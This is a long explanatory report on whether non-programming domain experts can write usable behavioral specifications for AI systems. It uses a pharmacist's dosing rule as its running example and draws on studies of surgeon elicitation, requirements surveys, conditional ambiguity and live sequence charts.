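# Can domain experts who do not program write usable behavioral specifications for AI systems?

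## What a behavioral specification is, and what makes one usable

A behavioral specification states what a system must, may and must not do, and under which conditions. A rule in it that requires or forbids a behavior is a constraint. Software engineers have written these specifications for decades, mostly for other engineers to build from. But when a hospital uses an AI assistant, the people who know how it should behave are doctors and pharmacists, few of whom can program.

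In this report, a domain expert is a person with professional knowledge of a field and no training in programming or formal logic. The second condition matters because many experiments cited about "non-programmers" in fact recruited computer science students or working developers.

Take a hospital pharmacist who writes one constraint for an assistant that helps ward staff with prescriptions:

> The assistant must not suggest a dose for a child unless the weight is recorded.

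Doctors calculate many children's doses per kilogram, so the rule's purpose is clear, and a colleague on the ward would probably accept it without question. But the wording leaves a lot open. How recent must the weight be? A toddler's weight from eight months ago is on record but no longer accurate. Does repeating a dose that a doctor has already prescribed count as suggesting one? Is a sixteen-year-old a child? Once there is a weight, must the assistant suggest a dose, or is it only allowed to? The rule covers only what happens without a weight, so an assistant that never suggested a dose would still comply.

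### Correct, complete, consistent, and read as meant

A rule is correct if it gives the verdict its author intended in every case it covers. A specification is complete if it gives a verdict in every case its author cares about. The pharmacist's rule has two faults that need different repairs. It is incorrect for the toddler, because it allows the dose, and it leaves a gap for the sixteen-year-old, because nobody can tell what it requires.

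An older, stricter definition of completeness comes from a recommended practice of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 1998), which newer standards have since replaced. It required a specification to define a response to every class of input that can arise, including invalid input. Hardly any document meets that definition. In *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution*, Zowghi and Gervasi (2003) remark that the only complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself, and they settle for completeness relative to a purpose. They also cite three criteria for a complete document from the software engineer Barry Boehm: it leaves nothing "to be determined", it mentions nothing undefined, and it is missing no information. Any careful reader can check the first two, for example by noticing that "child" needs a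 definition. Checking the third takes an expert, such as a pharmacist who would notice that the document has no rule for premature babies.

A specification is consistent if no set of its constraints conflicts. Suppose the pharmacist adds the rule "In an emergency the assistant must give a dose at once when a nurse asks." If an unweighed child then arrives in an emergency, no assistant can obey both rules. Zowghi and Gervasi call consistency an internal property because one can look for contradictions without knowing what anybody wanted, while completeness depends on knowledge outside the document. They also point out that improving one can damage the other. For example, the emergency rule filled a gap but created a conflict, and deleting the rule would bring the gap back.

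The last property concerns readers, because a rule that is exactly right in its author's mind can still fail if somebody else interprets it differently. IEEE called a specification unambiguous when every requirement has only one interpretation, and warned that the people who create a specification and the people who use it often have different backgrounds. A form that helps developers may make the text harder for users to follow, and vice versa. Whether a rule is unambiguous therefore depends on who reads it. Every pharmacist on the ward may agree on what "recorded" means, while the engineer who connects the assistant to the patient database may understand it differently.

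None of this vocabulary is settled. In September 2025, researchers in software engineering and formal methods (the mathematical description and checking of systems) spent a week on the subject at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Specification Engineering*, the seminar report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, records that the participants did not agree on what a specification is, and that one working group noted the field has no shared definitions of specification quality. The word most likely to mislead is "complete". *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a Microsoft Research article on turning informal wishes into checkable specifications, calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid behavior and complete if it rejects incorrect behavior. By that definition, the toddler with the old weight is a failure of completeness, whereas this report calls it an error.

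### Counting errors and gaps

Someone can measure both properties by applying the rule to a set of cases and comparing the verdicts with the author's own. The cases below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the pharmacist collects 100 requests about patients under 18 and notes for each whether the assistant may suggest a dose. A colleague then applies the written rule to the same requests, reading it to allow a dose whenever the patient's weight is recorded.

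- In 30 requests there is no weight on record, so the rule forbids a suggestion. The pharmacist agrees in 24. In the other 6 a nurse only wanted the assistant to repeat an existing prescription, and the pharmacist would have allowed it.
- In 50 requests there is a weight on record, so the rule allows a suggestion. The pharmacist agrees in 41. In the other 9 the weight is more than three months old, and the pharmacist would have forbidden it.
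- In 20 requests the colleague cannot reach a verdict. Twelve patients are 16 or 17, and eight have only a parent's estimate in the notes. The pharmacist would have allowed a suggestion in 11 of these 20.

The coverage rate is the share of all cases that get a verdict, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The error rate is the share of those verdicts that are wrong, here 15 of 80, or about 19%. Because the denominators differ, either rate can change without the other.

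| Version of the rule (invented cases) | Verdicts | Wrong | Coverage rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written; a recorded weight permits a suggestion | 80 | 15 | 80% | 19% |
| As written; a ban and nothing more | 30 | 6 | 30% | 20% |
| With "recorded in the last three months" added | 80 | 6 | 80% | 8% |
| "Must not suggest a dose for anyone under 18" | 100 | 58 | 100% | 58% |

The top two rows contain the same words, but the rule gives 50 fewer verdicts if the colleague takes "unless" to lift the ban without granting permission. The blanket ban in the bottom row gives a verdict for everybody, but most are wrong. An experiment that reports only errors will make narrow rules look better than they are, and one that reports only coverage will do the same for blunt rules.

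A single error rate also doesn't distinguish the 6 wrongly forbidden requests, which are a nuisance, from the 9 wrongly allowed ones, which could harm a child. Krishnamurthi and Nelson, in *The Human in Formal Methods*, suggest treating a set of tests or examples as a classifier, which sorts programs into good and faulty, and scoring it by precision and recall. A rule can be scored the same way. Of the 30 requests that the rule forbids, the pharmacist wanted 24 forbidden, a precision of 80%. Of the 33 covered requests that the pharmacist wanted to forbid, the rule catches 24, a recall of 73%. Machine-written specifications can also be too strict. In one example from *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that write specifications, a model wrote a working program and a specification that rejects one of the valid outputs.

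All of these scores need an answer key. Krishnamurthi and Nelson work with students, whose instructor already has the right specification, and they note that industry rarely has one. In the hospital, the answer key is the pharmacist's own list of 100 judgments. The scores depend on the mix of cases, so a study that picked mostly easy requests would give any rule high scores.

### Validation needs the expert, verification mostly does not

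Validation is checking that a specification describes the behavior its author wants, while verification is checking that a system obeys the specification, even if the author wanted something else.

To verify the assistant, an engineer can search its logs, without the pharmacist's help, for doses it suggested for children whose weight field was empty. If the search finds none, the assistant passes, even if it based a toddler's dose on a weight from eight months ago. To validate the rule, someone has to ask whether the assistant should have suggested that dose. The engineer can't answer, because only the pharmacist knows what the rule was meant to do.

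Sources that otherwise share little agree that a specification cannot be confirmed correct without the user. IEEE stated that no tool or procedure ensures correctness, and left it to the customer or user to judge whether a specification reflects the actual needs. Lahiri writes that there is no oracle (independent source of right answers) for the correctness of a specification "other than the user". *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that no formal guarantee is possible while the intention is only in the user's mind and the user has expressed it, probably imperfectly, in ordinary language.

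Better verification does not fix a faulty rule. Lahiri distinguishes among tests, which cover finitely many inputs; runtime checks, which cover every actual run; and proofs, which cover all possible inputs. Even a proof about the pharmacist's assistant would show only that it follows the faulty rule for every child who could be admitted.

The division of labor is a little less clean than the definitions suggest. IEEE noted that an ambiguous requirement is generally not verifiable, so an engineer who finds the assistant reading back an old prescription has to ask the pharmacist whether that was a "suggestion". Software can also do part of validation once somebody has supplied examples with known answers. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that returns the elements two lists share. It required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that none occur twice, and expert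 reviewers had labelled it "strong". An automatic check against altered outputs showed that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The pharmacist's rule has the same flaw, because the silent assistant satisfies it.

Software can also choose which examples to show the user. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped build, looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user whether a given output is right. In a controlled study of 15 professional developers working on programming problems, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. A pharmacist could probably answer the same kind of approve-or-reject question, but because the study included only developers, its result is at best a reason to try the method with domain experts.

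### One rule in four notations

The pharmacist wrote free text. Anyone who knows English can read it, with all the gaps listed above.

A controlled natural language is a restricted form of English, or of another language, whose sentences a program can translate into logic or code. In such a language, the rule might read: "If a patient is a child and the patient has no recorded weight then the assistant must not suggest a dose for the patient." This version makes clear whose weight is meant, which readers of the original had to infer, but it doesn't define "child" or specify how recent the recorded weight must be.

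A trigger-action rule has the form "if this happens, while these conditions hold, then do that". The pharmacist's rule could be written as "If the assistant is about to suggest a dose, while the patient is a child and the weight field is empty, then hold back the suggestion and ask for the weight." The writer has to name an event and an action. The original sentence had neither, because it described something that should not happen but not what the assistant should do instead.

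Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people misunderstand one widely used version, gloss its operators in plain English, roughly as follows:

- **always** x: x holds at every moment from now on.
- **eventually** x: x holds at least once, now or later.
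- x **until** y: y holds at some moment, and x holds at every moment before it.

The trap is in the last line, because y has to happen. An obvious attempt at the pharmacist's rule, for a single child, is

`(not dose) until weight`

A child who goes home without a weight on record, and without a suggested dose, violates this formula, although nothing went wrong that the pharmacist cared about. The remedy is a weaker "until" that also accepts the case where y never comes. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, uses it to express that one thing must precede another. Written out, it becomes

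`(always not dose) or ((not dose) until weight)`

This version no longer requires that anyone weigh the child. It has another peculiarity, though: the first weight ever recorded lifts the ban for good, so a birth weight would license a dose at the age of nine. To avoid that, one can write

`always (if dose then current_weight)`

where `current_weight` is a condition that the hospital's software switches off when a weight gets too old. All three formulas are fair attempts at the word "unless", and they treat real patients differently. If the hospital also wants staff to weigh every child they admit, that takes a separate constraint, and this one does need "eventually": `always (if admitted then eventually weight)`.

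Formal notation thus makes somebody answer the open questions, and it is quite possible to answer them without noticing.

Behavioral specifications can also be written as live sequence charts or rubrics. A live sequence chart is a diagram that a computer can execute. It shows the messages between objects, such as a nurse, an assistant and a patient record, and marks which events may, must or must not happen. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or program uses to grade a model's answer. For example, the pharmacist's rule could become a line that deducts ten points if the answer gives a child's dose without the child's weight.

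### Three tasks and two kinds of reader

The question "Can experts write specifications?" covers three tasks that studies test separately. In a writing task, the participant turns an intention or a description into a rule. In a reading and checking task, the participant explains a finished rule or decides whether a given case satisfies it. In a repair task, the participant changes a rule that has failed. The pharmacist wrote the original sentence. Checking would mean reading the first formula above and noticing the child who goes home unweighed. Repairing would mean fixing the toddler's case while keeping the 65 verdicts that were already right.

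Greenman and colleagues tested such tasks separately. Some questions asked participants to translate a formula into English, some to translate English into a formula, and some to decide whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. The participants were students in a logic course and researchers who already knew the notation, so none were domain experts in the sense used here. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge ready-made rules but not to write any, so their study tested only checking. Results on one task are weak evidence about another. Results about programming are also weak evidence about writing specifications. Krishnamurthi and Nelson argue that specifications differ enough from programs that teachers cannot simply reuse what they know about teaching programming, and conjecture that specifications may be harder to write because the writer has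 to consider every possible behavior.

Who or what reads the finished rule matters just as much. One kind of reader is a program that executes the rule literally. Greenman and colleagues note that when the writer has misunderstood a formula, there are no safeguards, and the tool applies it "blindly". For example, if a clerk has typed a zero into the weight field, a program that only checks whether the field is filled in will let the dose through.

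The other kind is a large language model, which interprets its instructions. People instruct it with an LLM policy, a set of written rules and guidelines meant to shape how the model behaves. A model might well recognize that no child weighs zero kilograms, but it might also accept a mother's remark in the chat as a recorded weight. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. A human developer would rely on knowledge of the field or ask. A model chooses based on patterns in its training data, typically the first reading, so a user who wanted the second gets code that looks fine but does the wrong thing.

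*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code built a working coding agent, a program that writes and changes software on request, from a 926-word prose specification. That agent then built another one from the same specification. A text that short cannot fix every detail of such a program, so the models must have filled in the rest. Monperrus also had a language model write the specification, so the experiment tests what models can build from prose and offers no evidence on what a domain expert can write.

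A system that interprets rules, such as a language model, can compensate for a poorly written rule or misapply a good one, and the author may never learn which happened. An expert whose rules fail in a literal rule engine might do well with a language model, or the reverse, so evidence from one may not apply to the other.

### Why the question has become practical

For a long time, the standard advice was that domain experts should not write specifications alone. IEEE recommended in 1998 that the customer and the supplier write the specification together, because usually neither is qualified to write a good one alone. Customers do not understand software development well enough, and suppliers do not understand the customer's field.

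Language models can now do much of the supplier's work. Chechik and colleagues expect that generating code from a high-level specification will probably become a dominant way of making software. Lahiri describes programmers becoming supervisors of AI systems, and sometimes consumers who never look at the code. For them, the specification becomes the main link between what they want and what the machine does. If producing the code no longer requires a programmer, the question is whether writing the specification still does.

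A Dagstuhl working group on usability listed domain experts among the people who work with specifications. Another group, on models of a field such as medicine or aviation, thought domain experts would do well to use a language model as a collaborator. The group advised against encouraging non-experts to build domain models with a language model's help, because non-experts cannot judge what the language model produces. This view treats knowledge of the field as more important than knowledge of the notation. These specialists in formal methods offered no experiment with pharmacists or lawyers to support it. Even the usability question that the organizers had planned the week around was how to make it easier for engineers to express what they want.

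## What experts leave out: elicitation studies and requirements surveys

A specification can lack a rule simply because nobody mentioned it, whatever notation is used. The hospital pharmacist knew that a toddler's old weight was useless but didn't say so because nobody asked.

### Tacit knowledge and the bottleneck

The standard account of such gaps is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). In the book's best-known example, most people can pick out an acquaintance's face in a crowd but cannot explain how they do it.

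People who collect software requirements use the term more loosely, for anything a customer knows but does not pass on, whatever the reason. It covers both a radiologist who cannot explain why a shadow on a scan looks wrong and the pharmacist, who could easily have explained about old weights but thought the point too obvious to write down. A good question will get the pharmacist to explain but may not help the radiologist do so.

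The builders of expert systems ran into both kinds of silence in the 1970s. An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's judgment, usually with a large set of if-then rules. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built to advise doctors on bacterial infections, had several hundred. The doctors mostly did not write the rules themselves. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on some cases, and came back with the bad results to ask what was missing. This went on for months or years. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, was describing it as the field's bottleneck by the late 1970s, and the phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" stuck. (One later answer was to have the expert add a rule only when the system got a real case wrong.)

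The bottleneck is weaker evidence on whether experts can write rules than its fame suggests, because an engineer always interviewed the expert. When a rule was missing, the doctor may have been unable to state it, or the engineer may not have asked or may have misunderstood the answer. The people reporting the trouble were also mostly system builders describing their own projects. Measuring how much experts leave out requires comparing what they say with a list of what they should have said.

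### Surgeons describing their own operations

Researchers at the University of Southern California made that comparison with surgeons. They mainly used cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which an analyst goes through a task with an expert and asks about the decisions behind each action.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons, each teaching a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards let them add anything they had forgotten. The researchers then held structured interviews, using the film as a prompt, and compiled a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, such as whether the bowel is clean enough to continue and how hard one can push without causing harm. They then marked which items each surgeon had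 mentioned while teaching.

All three surgeons had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. They mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps, but explained how to carry out only 50%, 30% and 26%. For decisions, the figures were 43%, 25% and 38%, so each surgeon left out more than half.

The weak point is the list. It came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so any decision that none of them mentioned even under questioning is absent from it, and the true omission rate could be higher. On the other hand, a single analyst decided what counted as a separate item, and an analyst who splits decisions finely will find more omissions. (The paper itself gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others.)

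*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) improves on this design. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway, and the researchers interviewed three other surgeons to help build a reference list of 46 items. The study also measured how much structured questions add to recall. The teaching surgeons produced an average of 20 items from recall alone and 31 with structured questions, which still left out a third of the list.

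The third study, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, got the structured interview. The researchers scored the description from the interview as about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. But because only one surgeon was interviewed, we can't separate the effect of the method from that surgeon's talent for explaining.

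| Study | Surgeons whose descriptions the researchers scored | Decisions left out without structured questions | What structured questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues, colonoscopy | 3 | 57%, 75% and 62% | Unknown, because the interviews supplied the list |
| Clark and colleagues, artery shunt | 10 | nearly 70% | About 70% more complete and accurate, from 1 surgeon |
| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, airway | 3 | 73% on average | From 44% to 66% of all items |

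These numbers come from at most 16 surgeons, and the percentages would surely change with a different procedure or analyst. But in all three studies, experts who were trying to be complete left out most of their decisions.

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the surgeons' omissions to practice. An expert who has performed a skill for years does it without conscious attention and loses access to the steps. A pharmacist writing rules may well forget less, because much of a colonoscopy is hand skill, whereas pharmacists look up many dosing rules in a book or teach them as rules. A writer can also reread the text the next day. But the surgeons left out decisions most often, and a decision with its conditions is close to what a constraint has to state. For example, "Stop pushing if the patient shows pain" would be a good rule, but an expert might not think to mention it.

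No surgeon in these studies wrote a rule, and nobody applied the descriptions to new patients to see whether they led to the right verdict. The colonoscopy researchers' form had a column for decisions that a surgeon described incorrectly, but they published only the share of steps, rather than cases, that surgeons described. That share is closer to a coverage rate than to an error rate.

The interviews also take a lot of time, which helps explain the interest in having language models lead them. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on theirs for one procedure.

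### What software companies complain about

Software companies encounter the same omissions when a requirement turns up after the programmers have finished. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a system should do and writing it down. Its largest ongoing survey is NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), whose first round, in 2012 and 2013, covered Germany and the Netherlands.

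The figure people usually quote comes from the second survey round, which Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues ran in ten countries in 2014 and 2015 and reported in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016). They invited one representative from each company, or from each independent business unit of a large one, and 228 completed the questionnaire. Each respondent chose and ranked the five most critical problems from a list of 21. The most common choice was "Incomplete and / or hidden requirements", which 109 respondents (48%) picked, followed by poor communication with the customer at 41%. Random choices would have given each problem about 24%.

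The complaint was among the top three in companies of every size, whether they planned their projects in advance or worked in short cycles. It is weak evidence of how many requirements are missing, because a company with one disastrous omission gives the same answer as a company with hundreds of small ones. The category also combines requirements the customer could not put into words, requirements the customer kept back, and requirements nobody asked about.

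When asked what causes incomplete requirements, software people mostly blamed their own side. Respondents who chose this problem gave 91 causes in their own words, and the two most common, at about 9% each, were weak qualification and lack of experience among the people collecting the requirements. Stakeholders who did not understand their own business accounted for about 4%. Across all 21 problems, 20 companies complained that the customer does not know what he wants. The blame on their own side fits the surgeon studies, where better questions recovered a good part of what the experts had left out. But the survey recorded only one party's impressions, because the customers' own specialists did not get a questionnaire.

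A third round in 2018 reached 42 countries, according to *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (2019). Wiesweg, Vogelsang and Mendez (2020), in *Data-driven Risk Management for Requirements Engineering*, count 488 respondents. They wanted to merge its data with the second round's but could not, because the questions had changed and different people had sorted the free-text answers in different ways. Comparing the two rounds therefore does not show whether hidden requirements have become more or less of a problem. *Req-Space* (2026), a study of visual tools for reviewing requirements, still cites the earlier survey of 228 companies, and sensibly warns that such surveys record practical concerns and do not measure whether reviews work.

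### Whether "if" also means "only if"

People also leave things out within a single sentence. "If the system detects an error, it shows a message" does not specify what happens when there is no error. One reader takes it to mean only that an error always produces a message, while another takes it to mean also that no message appears without an error. In logic, the first reading is an implication, "if A then B", and the second is an equivalence, "B exactly when A".

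Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, surveyed 104 people who work with requirements in industry. Most were developers, project managers, requirements engineers or testers, and 94% were not native speakers of English. They were not domain experts in the sense used here. The survey used eight conditional sentences from real documents, four about an automatic car door from Mercedes-Benz and four about spacecraft and other aerospace systems, plus four versions of the car-door sentences with the events replaced by letters. For each of the 12, the researchers asked what happens to the consequence if the condition does not occur.

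In 51% of the 1,248 answers, respondents said that the sentence does not define this, and in 46.9% they said that B does not occur. In the remaining 2.1%, they chose an option the researchers had included to catch careless reading. Experience made no detectable difference to how people answered this question.

People disagreed even about the car door, which everybody presumably understands: 54% read the condition as necessary and 45% as merely sufficient. For the aerospace sentences, 53% chose sufficient. Familiarity shifted the majority slightly but did not reduce the disagreement. The researchers assumed, without testing, that their participants knew about car doors and not about spacecraft, but it seems very unlikely that better measurement would have turned 54% into consensus.

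Respondents also disagreed about timing. Of the answers about when B happens, 30% were "at the same time as A", 20% "immediately after", 37% "at some later point", and 13% that timing was irrelevant. Most people read "while" as simultaneous, but they disagreed about "when" and "if". No wording reliably made clear whether A was necessary for B.

Nobody had asked the original writers what they meant, so the survey measures disagreement among readers but cannot show who misread. Still, readers split so evenly that a large share of them must have missed the writer's meaning in most of the sentences, whatever it was. Readers of the pharmacist's "unless" face the same choice.

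Even the formula that Fischbach and colleagues give for the stricter reading shows how slippery this is. Besides the implication, they require, in the notation used earlier:

`always (if not A then not (eventually B))`

They paraphrase the formula as "if A does not occur, then B does not occur either". But "always" applies the condition at every moment. Suppose A is pressing the button and B is the car door opening. If at any moment nobody is pressing the button, the formula forbids the door from opening from then on, even if someone presses the button later. The survey results are unaffected, since participants saw only plain English.

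The researchers advise authors to write down the negative case, for example with "else", and toolmakers to show people the negative case and ask whether it holds. A follow-up, *Automatic Creation of Acceptance Tests by Extracting Conditionals from Requirements* (2022), describes software that generates tests for either reading.

### Ambiguous documents and the people who can ask

Studies that looked for bugs caused by ambiguous requirements in software projects found few, which is surprising if half of all readers can misread an "if".

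The most detailed study, *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010), is a post-mortem of a Dutch data-processing project. The project took over 40,000 hours against an estimate of 10,000, and it ended in May 2009 after independent testers found more than 100 blocking faults. The contractor blamed the requirements document. Three experienced engineers from outside the project each wrote down how they understood 102 of the document's 279 requirements, then compared their readings. They had at least two plausible readings for 66 of the 102 requirements, and three for 25.

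The study traced 40 of the serious issues to their causes, including all five that seemed to come from ambiguity. Only one of those five did, because the document required batch jobs to finish within "a reasonable time frame" and the two sides never agreed on what was reasonable. Five of the 40 issues came from requirements that were missing altogether, and the contractor admitted that 27 were mistakes in the software.

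That last category may include some misreadings. The study attributed an issue to ambiguity only if the software satisfied the requirement on one valid reading and the testers rejected it on another. If a developer misread a sentence and later conceded the point, the issue would have been counted among the 27. But it would take many such cases to turn a single issue into the main cause of the failure.

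*Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (Frattini, 2024) found much the same at Ericsson, the telecommunications company. The study started from 100 issue reports that Ericsson staff had traced to the requirements phase, but 21 turned out to have unrelated causes. In the breakdown of the rest, missing requirements account for 53 entries, inconsistent ones for 11 and ambiguous ones for 8. Frattini also interviewed eight of the company's software engineers, who explained why a poor requirement often does little harm. It matters less if the engineer helped to write it, has long experience, or can talk to the people behind it. Frattini cites two earlier studies that agree about ambiguity, the Dutch post-mortem and *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013).

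*Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025), which deals with requests from users of open-source software, gives the usual explanation that ambiguity is rarely a problem in an ordinary company because people discuss it until it is gone. The Dutch developers did this. They knew from the first day that the document was unclear, and they spent 180 budgeted hours on workshops with the customer. De Bruijn and Dekkers consider ambiguity dangerous when a reader settles on one meaning without noticing that there was another.

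These results come from readers who noticed ambiguities and asked about them. A rule engine does neither, and a language model, as Lahiri noted, often just picks one interpretation. We therefore can't assume that the finding that ambiguity does little damage holds for rules that go straight from the pharmacist to a machine.

Missing requirements are harder to resolve through conversation than vague ones. Developers in both companies could ask what a vague sentence meant, but nobody asks about a rule on premature babies that isn't in the document. This may be why omissions outnumber ambiguities in both sets of issue reports. However, an issue tracker is a biased record because it contains the problems that got through, while a misunderstanding that two people clear up in conversation takes time but isn't recorded. All the people in these studies were also software professionals. Nobody recorded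 who had written each faulty requirement, so the counts cannot be turned into an error rate for domain experts.

### Scenarios that business staff are meant to write

Behavior-driven development tries to keep the conversation and get an automatic test out of it. Dan North, a British software developer, proposed it in the 2000s. Business staff, developers and testers agree on concrete examples of what the software should do, and write each one down in a fixed form:

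> **Given** a three-year-old patient with no weight on record
> **When** a nurse asks the assistant for a dose of paracetamol
> **Then** the assistant asks for the weight and suggests no dose

A programmer writes code for each type of line so that a tool such as Cucumber can run the scenario against the real system. The pharmacist can read and write the text without programming, as long as someone else supplies that code. A scenario also avoids the problem with "if", because it describes one case and implies nothing about the others.

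Good figures on who writes the scenarios are hard to find. People in the industry often complain that developers and testers write them and that business staff rarely look at them. The sample of Fischbach and colleagues gives a rough idea of who handles requirements in general. Of their 104 participants, 78% collected requirements as part of their job, and the most common roles were all in software projects. However, the researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so they would probably have missed domain experts such as pharmacists even if those experts regularly wrote scenarios.

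Scenarios can have the same omissions as the surgeons' lectures, no matter who writes them. An assistant that accepts out-of-date weights would pass the test above. A second scenario with an outdated weight would expose the problem, but only someone who has already thought of outdated weights is likely to write it.

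## Live sequence charts: a method designed for non-programmers, and its pilot studies

A Given-When-Then scenario tests a program that somebody else has written. David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, wanted scenarios to replace the program. People would describe what should happen in different situations, and a computer would run the descriptions together as a working system. The notation for this is the live sequence chart, which Harel and Werner Damm proposed in 1999. Its designers expected domain experts to be among its users, so studies of it could provide evidence on whether experts who don't program can write usable specifications.

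### What a chart contains

*Specifying and executing behavioral requirements* (Harel and Marelly, 2003) describes the language of live sequence charts. Each person, device or piece of software in a chart has a vertical line called a lifeline. An arrow from one lifeline to another represents a message, such as a click or a request, and time runs down the page.

A chart that states a rule has two parts, a prechart at the top and a main chart below it. Whenever the events in the prechart happen in the specified order, the events in the main chart must follow.

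The author marks each event as hot, meaning it must happen, or cold, meaning it may happen. The author marks conditions the same way. If a cold condition is false, the computer leaves that part of the chart, but a false hot condition means the system has broken its requirements. The author can also list events that must not happen while the chart is running. To forbid a whole sequence, the author puts it in the prechart and a hot condition that is always false in the main chart, so that completing the sequence counts as a violation.

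The pharmacist's rule might become the following chart, with lifelines for the nurse, the assistant and the patient record:

- Prechart: the nurse asks the assistant for a dose (cold).
- Main chart, condition: the patient is a child and the record has no weight (cold).
- Main chart, next: the assistant asks the nurse for the weight (hot).
- Main chart, last: the nurse enters the weight in the record (cold).
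- Forbidden until the chart ends: the assistant suggests a dose.

Suppose a nurse asks for a dose of paracetamol for a three-year-old. The request completes the prechart, so the main chart starts. The computer finds no weight on record and moves to the hot event, in which the assistant asks for the weight. Entering the weight is cold, so the computer can wait indefinitely, and the chart is not violated if the child goes home unweighed. When the nurse enters 14 kilograms, the chart and the ban both end. For the toddler whose recorded weight is eight months old, the condition is false, and the chart closes without doing anything.

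Even after the nurse enters the weight, the assistant doesn't suggest a dose, because no chart requires it to. Harel and Marelly compare the software that runs the charts to an "over-obedient citizen" who carries a book of rules everywhere, does only what the rules require, and never breaks one rule to follow another. The pharmacist therefore needs another chart, in which a request for a dose leads to a suggestion. The English rule had the same gap, but anyone who runs the chart sees it on the first try.

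### Demonstrating the rules and trying them out

Drawing a chart requires knowing the notation, so Harel and Marelly devised play-in, which lets people demonstrate the behavior on a mock interface instead. Someone must first build the interface, with buttons and displays that do nothing. In their main example, a pocket calculator, the user clicks the on-switch, and the software adds the click to a prechart. The user then right-clicks the light and picks "on" from a menu, sets the display to 0 and its color to green, and the software fills in the main chart. Harel and Marelly say that domain experts and even potential users could do this.

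Addition is harder to demonstrate than switching on a light. A user who clicks 9, + and 7 and sets the display to 16 has described only that sum. To cover all sums, the user has to store the two numbers under names such as "Num1" and "Num2" and choose addition from a list of functions that somebody has programmed. The user also has to tie storing the first number to the click on the plus button, because otherwise the software may store whatever is on the display as soon as the chart becomes active. To see why this matters, the user has to understand variables and order of execution, which make up a good part of an introductory programming course.

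Play-out runs all the charts together. The user operates the mock interface as if it were the finished product, while the software keeps track of every chart and carries out whatever the charts require. The user doesn't need to know the notation, or even which charts exist. A pharmacist could validate the charts this way by asking for a dose for the toddler and seeing whether one appears, but would still have to think of testing that case.

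Running charts together also exposes conflicts between them. Suppose the pharmacist also turns the emergency rule into a chart, so that when the nurse flags an emergency and asks for a dose, the assistant must suggest one before sending anything else. For an unweighed child, the weighing chart forbids a dose until the nurse has entered a weight, and requires the assistant to ask for it. But the emergency chart forbids the assistant from asking until it has suggested a dose. Unless the nurse enters a weight unasked, the assistant sends nothing, which is worse than following either chart alone.

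Gordon and Harel (2014), in *Steps towards Scenario-Based Programming with a Natural Language Interface*, acknowledge that such contradictions can arise subtly from many scenarios. Basic play-out picks arbitrarily among the events the charts allow next, so it can also run into a violation that a different choice would have avoided. More advanced versions look ahead, and some can show that a set of charts is inconsistent, but no tool can determine which of the two charts the pharmacist should give up.

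### Typing the rules in restricted English

Michal Gordon, who also publishes as Gordon-Kiwkowitz, worked with Harel on a way to type charts in a controlled natural language, described in *Generating Executable Scenarios from Natural Language* (Gordon and Harel, 2009). The software turns "when the user clicks the button, the light turns on" into a chart with the click in the prechart and the light in the main chart. It marks the click as cold and the light as hot, because the event in the "when" clause may or may not happen, but the rest must follow if it does. Writers can override these defaults with "may" and "must".

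When the software finds more than one reading, it underlines the problem and offers the user a list of possible fixes, much as a spelling checker does. "The controller toggles the light", for instance, could describe a message from the controller to the light or something the controller does by itself. The software also checks whether a new noun refers to a new object or to an existing one under another name.

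These questions settle what a sentence refers to, but they don't catch a sentence that is clear and wrong. In one of Gordon and Harel's rules for a digital watch, a button switches the display from time to date, "otherwise" from date to time. They point out that with "and" in place of "otherwise", the display would change to the date and immediately back, so the button would seem to do nothing. Both versions are good English and produce a valid chart.

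The same paper appears to contain a slip of this kind. It quotes an informal requirement that the watch's alarm should beep for two seconds unless someone presses a button earlier, but in the controlled English version, the beeper turns off after two minutes. One of the figures must be wrong, and the software would accept either. Gordon and Harel also had to decide whether pressing a button cancels the alarm or only stops the noise, and they relied on their knowledge of how watches work.

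### Do people naturally think in scenarios?

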